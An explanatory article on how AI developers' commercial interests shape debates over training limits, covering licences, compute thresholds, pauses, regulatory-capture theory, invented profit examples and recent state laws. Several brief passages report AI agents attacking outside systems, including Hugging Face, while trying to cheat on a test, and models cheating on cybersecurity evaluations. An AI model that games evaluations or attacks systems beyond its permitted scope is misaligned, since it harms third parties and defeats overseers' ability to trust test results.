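# How AI developers' commercial interests shape arguments about who may train advanced models

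## What training limits are and which companies they affect

A training limit is an externally imposed rule on who may train an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model, how large the model may be, or when training may go ahead. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which only a few companies can afford to build. Supporters mainly cite safety, arguing that a capable enough model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or might act outside its developer's control. Training limits also affect which companies can sell advanced models, so the companies that know most about the risks have a financial interest in the rules.

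### What training involves and what it costs

A language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions and answers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in huge amounts of text, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and slightly corrects the weights. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer later trains the model on worked examples and scored tasks until it follows instructions and does useful work. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the largest training runs now take more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

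Chips are the main expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, attributed 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy. The group projected that if costs kept growing at the same rate, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive run at under a million dollars a decade ago and hundreds of millions today, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. These estimates are rough, and they about double if the same runs are priced at cloud rental rates instead of the cost of owning the chips.

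A rule that counts only the final training run leaves out much of a developer's computing. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of spending on research computing at both MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed this spending before going public.

A trained model is stored as a file of weights, which its developer can keep private or publish. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access, so they can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, or withdraw a model. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese developers are now the default source of these open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026).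 US businesses use them too. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) attributes this to lower cost, the chance to customise a model with a company's own data, and protection against frontier developers that might become competitors.

### Five kinds of training limit

The strictest ordinary limit on training is a licence requirement. A developer must apply to a public body and may not start training until that body agrees, so the burden of proof lies with the applicant. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate a licensing agency for the most capable models. OpenAI's latest proposal is partly similar. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive capability threshold before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company did not specify the first threshold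 or how developers would pass it.

A compute threshold is a milder limit. Developers may train models above a stated amount of computation, but doing so brings duties, usually testing and disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework from June 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that the European Union used in its AI Act of 2024. The framework covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Without this financial condition, a rule written for a few large companies would in time cover many smaller ones, because more models exceed a fixed threshold every year. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Anthropic's threshold, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. On current trends, there would be about 30 such models by the start of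 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Under a power to block training, developers can train models without prior approval, but the government may stop a particular run if it finds evidence of serious danger. The power's effect depends largely on how early officials learn of a run and what evidence they need, since they cannot test a model that does not yet exist.

A temporary pause stops training for a set period or until some condition holds. The best-known example is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which asked developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much, but that this has changed. A pause is a training limit only when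 someone outside the company imposes it. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, and OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models, but each company chose to stop and can choose to resume.

A ban on training has no end date. It might cover all training above some level of capability, or all training by a certain class of developer. It applies only within the country that imposes it, so the closest the US government could come to banning Chinese frontier training would be to ban the use of the resulting models. Olson reports that US businesses might revolt against such a ban.

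### Limits on training and limits on release

A release limit lets a developer train a model but requires it to meet some condition before offering the model to customers or publishing its weights. Companies often accept release limits while opposing limits on training.

The main power in Anthropic's June framework is over the release of models. The government could block or deter a dangerous deployment and impose fines tied to a company's global revenue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and adds that more aggressive measures may follow if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". OpenAI made a similar request on 9 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the request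 included incident reports, independent assessment and a compulsory check before deployment that a model behaves as its developer intends.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also distinguishes between training models and releasing them, though he is on the other side of the debate. In mid-September he wanted companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. Days later, he said that developers who cannot control their models should not ship them, and he backed outside auditors, as Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'*. The two statements are consistent. Customers need Nvidia's chips to train a model even if they are later barred from selling it, though blocked releases may eventually discourage them from training the next one.

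The difference is nearly as large for a developer. Under a release limit, it can still use the trained model internally, while under a training limit it has no model to use. Internal use is very valuable because, by Amodei's account, progress has sped up mainly through AI's ability to help build the next generation of AI. Open-weight developers release a model by publishing its weights, which they cannot undo. A government can interrupt a closed service very quickly. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two models on 12 June 2026. An equivalent order could not withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

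Release limits also leave a safety gap, because a check before release comes too late to prevent accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked outside computer systems while the company was testing them. In September, Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. By November he wanted legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. This goes partway towards limits on training, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

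### What each group stands to gain or lose

The companies do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation. In July 2026, a new release from Moonshot, a Chinese open-weight developer, alarmed officials in Washington, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out Nvidia's commercial reason, which is that open models are cheaper and could leave more of the money spent on AI for hardware. Huang argued for open models again to members of the House of Representatives on 1 December, according to *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (EconoTimes).

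OpenAI appears on both sides of the debate. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) refers to a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls, but OpenAI also signed the July letter, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. A company can oppose broad restrictions and still want narrow ones, and OpenAI has published open-weight models.

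In the table, the gains and losses follow from each group's business. The positions are the latest known ones, with their dates.

| Group | Could gain from training limits | Could lose from training limits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed frontier models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | A lead that newcomers cannot close; a slowdown in which no rival overtakes | Revenue from delayed models; the use of new models in their own research | Anthropic: against a pause, for speed limits and a government power to block release (November). OpenAI: for shared safeguards before each new threshold (by 1 December). Google: among four companies that endorsed a potential pause (September, Olson) |
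| Developers of open-weight models (Moonshot and Alibaba in China; Nvidia and others in the US) | Time to catch up, if the limits bind only US frontier developers | The freedom to train larger models; for Chinese developers, US customers if restrictions on use follow | Moonshot and Alibaba: none known. Nvidia and Meta: against broad restrictions on open weights (July, Miller) |
| Sellers of chips and cloud computing (Nvidia, Microsoft) | Little directly; some extra sales if customers turn from closed models to open ones | Orders for chips and server time | Nvidia: against slowing down, for outside auditors (September, Dina); for open models (1 December, EconoTimes). Microsoft: against broad restrictions on open weights (July, Miller) |
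| Startups and their investors | Exemption, if they stay below the threshold; for holders of frontier developers' shares, a protected lead | Cheap open models to build on; the chance to reach the frontier themselves | Divided. The investors Gavin Baker and Bill Gurley warn of benefits to the leading developers (September, Olson) |

Olson describes Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as endorsing a potential pause, but two of their chief executives have rejected that reading. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Altman wrote that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

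Investors are divided because they hold stakes in competing companies. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its shareholders now have a direct interest in whether a limit protects the company's lead or delays its products. A fund that backs a challenger benefits if that lead shrinks. A general slowdown could hurt both groups; global markets dipped on the Monday after the four companies spoke up.

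### Two forms of regulatory capture

Critics of the frontier developers often describe the developers' proposals as regulatory capture. The term goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that this is likely in AI because officials lack technical knowledge and turn to the companies that have it. Those companies recommend standards that mirror their own practices, and competitors with fewer resources or different technology struggle to comply. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as regulatory capture and has argued that a slowdown arranged by the frontier developers could preserve their lead.

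An industry can also capture regulation by keeping a rule from being made. Dickinson quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, under which capture occurs when "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", and an industry affects intervention just as much by preventing it. One US case comes close to this. In 2025, supporters of preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one, tried to block state AI regulation without putting any federal law in place. Amodei publicly opposed the attempt, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also criticizes Anthropic, arguing that the worst arrangement available is a few companies racing for customers and investors without outside constraint, and that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

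Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends rules, or keeps them from being made, to serve its own interest against the public's. A rule that suits Anthropic is not capture if the public needs the same rule. Baker allowed for something like this in calling Amodei surely sincere while noting that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". A missing rule is capture only if the public needed it and industry pressure kept it out. Dickinson would say that the public usually doesn't need the missing rule, because the existing law of fraud, contract and negligence already covers most of the harm. That argument is unlikely to satisfy people who think a single training run could end in catastrophe, since lawsuits come only after the harm.

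### Why a company may want limits on others but not on itself

How a training limit affects a company depends mostly on who else has to obey it. Writing about Anthropic's six-week delay, Amodei said US frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by three months. If it alone waits six weeks, it loses about half its lead. If every developer waits six weeks, it loses none, and if only its rivals wait, its lead grows to four and a half months. The company can therefore resist a limit that applies only to itself, accept one that applies to everyone and welcome one that applies only to its rivals, without changing its mind about how dangerous AI is. OpenAI openly argues that a developer that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors.

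The same rule can burden some companies more than others, since a large company that already tests its models and pays outside evaluators has less to change than a newcomer. Stanciuc says that a company asking for regulation is "usually asking to be regulated in a particular way".

Sincere fear can lead to the same demands. An executive who believes that frontier models are dangerous, and that the company's own precautions are better than its rivals', will want the rivals restrained first. Amodei objects to a pause partly for this kind of reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. A company that only wanted to protect its lead could make the same argument.

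## How a limit on training can raise or lower a developer's profits

Outsiders can estimate what a company would earn from a rule more easily than they can judge whether the company is sincere, and economists have mostly studied the earnings. Critics of AI developers draw heavily on three texts published between 1971 and 1983, but these texts support the critics less than the slogans taken from them suggest.

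### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler described regulation as something industries buy from political parties with votes and money. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, so an industry with political influence has reason to use that power. It may ask for cash, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought control of entry was usually worth more than cash, because newcomers would share any subsidy. He explained US oil import quotas this way. They cost consumers $5 billion a year, though refiners would have been equally satisfied with half that amount in cash. Opposition is weak because each consumer loses too little to justify learning about the rule and fighting it.

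Large firms do not get everything they want from this process. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Exemptions for small AI developers fit the same pattern.

Stigler's best-known claim is that industry "as a rule" acquires its own regulation. An essay in ProMarket calls this an overclaim and lists it first among the weaknesses of his article. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version of Stigler's claim, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Drug companies must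 prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms bear that cost far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close or merge. AI safety rules could easily weaken competition in the same way.

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how private and public reasons for a rule can work together. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared losing costly ones. The title refers to two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. Regulators are content too, since a simple, uniform law is easy to administer. In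 *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. The comparison is inexact because a frontier developer has to obey the rule it asks for, whereas a bootlegger ignores the Sunday law. The developer therefore profits only if the rule hurts rivals enough to make up for its own compliance costs.

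### When a rule pays for itself

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when that happens. In their comparison, raising rivals' costs is safer for a company than predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive competitors out. The rivals need not leave the market, the profit comes at once, and the company does not need larger cash reserves than its rivals. The paper also notes that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

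Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. When the competitors' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It gains if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its own average cost. Rearranged, the condition is:

rise in leader's average cost < k × rise in rivals' marginal cost

where k = (1 − s)r / [(1 − s)r + d]

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The leader's market share is s, r measures how strongly the rivals' supply responds to price, and d measures how strongly customers' demand does. If customers will pay almost anything, d is near zero and k is near one, so the leader can raise its price by nearly as much as its rivals' costs rise. The strategy fails if customers readily go without, because k is then near zero. If the leader has half the market, r = 2 and d = 1, then k = 0.5, and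 the leader gains if its own average cost rises by less than half as much as its rivals' marginal cost.

A training limit can delay products as well as raise costs, so a simpler sum is more useful here. A company gains from a rule when:

profit taken from weakened rivals > compliance cost + profit lost to delay

Each term measures a change from what would have happened without the rule, so a rival that would have failed anyway adds nothing to the left-hand side.

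### A fixed cost, with and without an exemption

In an invented example, a rule makes every developer spend $20 million a year on audits, testing staff and reports, regardless of its sales, without delaying any products. The rule costs a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue 0.1% of that revenue, compared with 20% for a developer with $100 million.

Despite these percentages, the rule has so far only made Large $20 million poorer. Large gains only if Small loses customers. Suppose Small made a profit of $15 million before the rule. It would now lose $5 million a year, so it stops training models. If Large gets $40 million of Small's revenue and keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it gains $12 million, which is $8 million less than it spends on compliance. If ten companies like Small stop training models, Large gains $120 million in profit from their customers, or $100 million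 after compliance. If Small had been making $30 million, it would still make $10 million under the rule and stay in business, and Large would take nothing from it.

Large takes nothing in that last case because a fixed cost does not change what Small pays to serve one more customer, so Small has no reason to raise its prices. The price effect in Salop and Scheffman's model depends on marginal cost, so it does not arise here. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can still profit when everyone's fixed costs rise, even if its own rise by more than its rivals', but only if the increase makes some rival leave the market or stay out of it. It is enough that losing a competitor helps the remaining firms more when there are fewer of them, as in most standard models of competition between a few firms. Consumers are worse off because fewer companies compete for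 them.

If the rule in this example exempts companies that earn under $500 million, Small pays nothing and keeps its customers. Large still pays $20 million but gains no customers from Small, so the rule leaves it worse off.

The rule now affects competition mainly near the cutoff. Medium earns just under $500 million and also keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar. One more contract would put it over the cutoff and cost it $20 million a year, or 4% of revenue. It would need about $67 million in new sales to earn that back. Unless it expects revenue to reach about $567 million, it earns more by staying under the cutoff, perhaps by turning customers away or holding back a product. Large may pick up some of that business. Medium could also sell itself to Large, which already pays the $20 million and might not have to pay it twice. An exemption therefore protects the smallest companies but gives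 those approaching the cutoff a reason to stop growing or to sell.

### The thresholds in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with an exemption of this kind. The laws combine a compute threshold with heavier duties for companies with large revenues, and none requires a developer to get permission before training.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a company from splitting itself up to escape the heavier duties placed on large developers.

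All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who disclose serious dangers. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property.

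Large frontier developers bear the expensive duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The law's fine for breaking its transparency and reporting rules applies only to them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

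New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A startup that spent its investors' money on training could have met that test before it had many customers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's revenue figure instead, so the same startup would not face the heavier duties. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

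Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference. The audit is probably the closest real equivalent of the fixed cost in the example, since an auditor's bill is unlikely to grow in proportion to a client's sales. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that large developers in Illinois must also pay proportional fees towards the cost of running the law, so some of their costs are not fixed.

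| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue above which heavier duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers, from 2028 |
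| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Date | Signed September 2025 | In force 1 January 2027 | In force 1 January 2027 |

The compute threshold already excludes most startups, regardless of revenue. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Because the threshold is fixed, it will protect fewer startups as more models pass it. This is one reason Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would rather regulate companies than models. The revenue test is a partial step toward regulating companies. California's Department of Technology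 must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

Amodei has pointed to the $500 million revenue thresholds in California and New York as evidence that such laws can spare small companies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, replies that startups say the exemptions still leave them with higher compliance burdens. The startups are partly right. A frontier developer below the threshold still has to publish reports and disclose incidents, and a growing company has to prepare for the heavier duties before they apply. Large customers may also demand similar paperwork from suppliers that the law exempts. But Frazier gives no figures, and the duties that remain for small developers look cheap next to a yearly audit. The startups have not shown that their burden comes anywhere near the 20% of revenue in the example.

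### A pause

A pause costs a developer far more in delayed products than in paperwork. In another invented example, training stops for three months. Leader's next model would add $100 million a month to its profits, so the delay costs it $300 million. Its closest competitor, Follower, is working on a model that would take $150 million a month from Leader after its release.

| What rivals do during the pause | Profit Leader keeps from rivals | Profit Leader loses to delay | Net result for Leader |
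|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's model is also three months late | $450 million | $300 million | Gains $150 million |
| Follower's model comes out on time | Nothing | $300 million | Loses $300 million |
| Follower's model is three months late, but a rival outside the rule takes $100 million a month of the same business | $150 million | $300 million | Loses $150 million |

If everyone stops, Leader keeps its position for three more months, which in this example is worth more than the new model would have earned. Without a close competitor like Follower, the pause would have protected nothing and Leader would have lost the full $300 million. A company with a secure lead therefore has less commercial reason to want a pause than one that is about to lose its lead. Amodei says the leading US developers are only a few months apart, so most of them are probably in the less secure position.

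Follower can catch up if the pause does not really stop it, for example because it finished its training run just before the pause began or can train a competitive model below the compute threshold. Leader breaks even only if the pause delays Follower by at least two months. The wording of a pause therefore matters a great deal commercially. A rule that stops only the largest runs holds back the companies at the frontier and gives everyone else time to improve. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one would most hurt companies that rely heavily on AI in their own research, which probably include the leaders.

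A rival that the rule doesn't cover can turn Leader's gain into a loss, even if every domestic competitor obeys. Stigler made a similar point in a footnote about rules that cover only part of a market, where "the pressure of excluded supply is very difficult to resist". In a US pause, Chinese open-weight developers would be the excluded supply. In the example, Leader still gains as long as the outsider takes less than $50 million a month of the business Follower would have won. Above that, Leader has a commercial reason either to oppose the pause or to ask for restrictions on foreign models as well.

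### Sacks's fixed-cost argument

David Sacks made the best-known recent version of the capture argument, which *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December. Amodei had called for compulsory risk assessments, audits and other outside controls. Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if a lab sells a single family of models, but that they would not work for the "long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise", meaning the many specialised models that businesses build or adapt for their own use.

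Without an exemption, Sacks is right about the relative burden, because Large can easily afford $20 million and Small may have to close. The remark about a single model family also points to a factor the example leaves out, the number of models a company has. If a developer had to spend $20 million on each model, a company with ten custom models would pay $200 million, while a company with one family might pay only $20 million.

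Krattenmaker and Salop, in *Exclusion and Antitrust*, propose asking two questions about conduct of this kind: whether it raises rivals' costs, and whether the company then gains power over prices. Sacks addresses only the first, so he hasn't shown that the big labs would gain. Large can absorb a $20 million cost and still lose from the rule unless enough rivals close or stay out of the market. Many companies with custom models don't compete with the frontier developers at all.

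An exemption removes most of the problem for small firms. Under the three state laws, a company earning $100 million would owe no audit or safety framework, and most custom models use far less computing than the threshold. Businesses that adapt very large models are a harder case, because SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. It is unclear how this applies to a company that modifies someone else's open-weight model. Even if such a company were covered, the heavier duties would begin only at $500 million in revenue. Sacks was criticising a proposed federal law, so whether his criticism holds depends largely on whether that law has a similar exemption. Anthropic's June framework has one, since it applies only to developers with large AI revenues or research budgets.

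However, exempting small developers sacrifices some safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially open-weight ones. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further laws. Extending the expensive duties to those companies may be safer, but it would make Sacks's objection much stronger, because a rule that covers only large developers is easier to defend against the charge of capture.

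The fixed-cost argument applies poorly to a pause. Leader's $300 million loss comes from delayed sales, and a company with larger sales generally has more to lose. A startup that trains above the threshold could still suffer badly. If it had six months of cash and nothing to sell, a three-month pause would use up half its money, because it would still be paying its staff and renting chips. Sacks's conclusion might then be correct, but because of the startup's running costs rather than the cost of complying. A startup that trains below the threshold would avoid this problem and might even catch up.

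### Profit and motive

None of these calculations can show that a company supports a rule because it would profit from it. Stigler's own two tests measured outcomes, not why anyone supported a rule. The first found that in the early 1930s, US states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways specialised in long journeys and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two findings suggest private influence, but the third also fits a public concern, since heavy trucks damage weak roads. The second test was on occupational licensing, and Stigler conceded that its results were "not robust".

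In Yandle's theory, the bootlegger and the Baptist want the same law, which makes their motives even harder to infer. One person can also have both the bootlegger's and the Baptist's reasons. The R Street Institute, though critical of AI regulation, accepts that people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns and that such alliances "need not be cynical".

A company may also support a rule that costs it money. Anthropic backed SB 53, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, even though the law exempts smaller rivals from the expensive duties that Anthropic must meet. Based on the exemption example, Anthropic should lose slightly from the law. Its support is some evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument, but it does not prove good faith, because a company may accept a mild rule to avoid a harsher one later.

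## Arguments that only some developers should train advanced models

Developers argue that frontier models need a licence or a safety test, that some models are too dangerous to publish, that China should not have advanced chips, or that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones. They seldom ask outright for fewer competitors, but each argument, if accepted, would help the companies that make it. Each also contains claims that an outsider can check.

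### Licences and mandatory tests

When OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, the company's GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market. Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He argued that the risks would grow as models became more capable and that companies could not manage them without government. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, since nobody may build a reactor without a licence. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed.

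Of the other two witnesses, Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and did not think a new agency was necessary. IBM sold AI to businesses, so a licence requirement could also have hurt its business. Gary Marcus, a retired professor known for criticising the industry's methods, had no frontier model to protect but still asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs.

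Two years later, Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). A licence is worth most to a company with a clear lead, and OpenAI's lead had shrunk by then, so the change suited its commercial interest. It also suited the new administration, which disliked AI regulation. In June 2026, OpenAI again proposed outside evaluation, but under its proposal the evaluator could not block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

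Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic asked for a power to block advanced models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that disclosure rules were enough in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have required useless work. He says Anthropic's own safety policy had this problem: under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort could go to things that turned out not to matter. By his account, the situation changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability put banks and critical infrastructure at risk. He thinks biological risks may come next, and he now wants binding tests like those for aircraft.

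The legislative proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), applies to developers that pass both the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and one of two financial tests, on revenue or research spending. For those developers it would work as follows:

1. The developer tests its models in four risk areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
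2. It publishes a summary of the results and a fuller risk report at least every six months. It tells the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.
3. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer reads the unredacted report, gets access to the most capable models, and publishes its own assessment, including any disagreements.
4. A government agency reviews all this. It can act if documents are missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or short of time and access, or if an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

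The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. These powers are the least settled part of the plan. In his essay, Amodei asks for the power to block outright, while the framework offers lawmakers a range of options. In one, the agency would have to go to court for every remedy. In another, it could act only on the specific failures in the fourth step, not on its own view of the risk.

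The June proposal does not require developers to get permission to train. But few companies will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model they may not be able to sell, so a strict enough release test also influences who trains. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training runs too. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) calls this "something close to a license to train".

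The proposal would give Anthropic little advantage over small rivals, because it exempts them. It could give Anthropic more of an advantage over large developers that publish their weights, because those developers cannot obey an order to restrict a model already in use. The proposal also sets up channels for reporting distillation (training one model on another's answers), and these mostly protect companies with closed models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic filed a draft for its stock-market listing in the same month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of locking in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

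Other terms of Anthropic's proposal are harder to explain as self-interest. The company would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest measures in the proposal, and developers that followed those rules could still be sued.

Parties that do not profit from Anthropic's sales have provided good evidence for the cyber risk. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cited security concerns when it acted against two Anthropic models in June. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it had ever tested had tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. The case for the biological risk, which Amodei presented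 as a forecast in June, is weaker.

The most serious difficulty is that Anthropic's plan depends on evaluators and standards that mostly do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's plan for the same reason and adds that much of the work would fall to policymakers, not the company. Officials might then borrow their tests from the leading developers, which is how Dickinson expects capture to happen. Anthropic concedes that independent evaluation is immature. It suggests pooled funding, public ratings of evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment, so that companies cannot choose a lenient evaluator. These measures would make evaluators more independent but would not determine who writes the first tests. A government body with its own technical staff, like the British institute, would be a better solution, and Anthropic also supports building one.

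### Whether open-weight models are too dangerous to release

Both sides agree that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Anyone arguing for a ban on publishing must also show that the model can do serious harm, that attackers would gain more from it than defenders would, and that attackers couldn't get an equally good model elsewhere.

After Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came close to the best US models, some US officials considered forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models. Few companies openly defend such a ban, but critics blamed Anthropic. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese open-model startup, found it telling that Anthropic had not signed the industry's letter in defence of open weights, according to The Next Web. In a post Anthropic published a few days after the letter, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a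 ban and that harmless open-weight models are a public good. He pointed out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, so the proposed ban would not stop them. He acknowledged that it "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said this was never his goal.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

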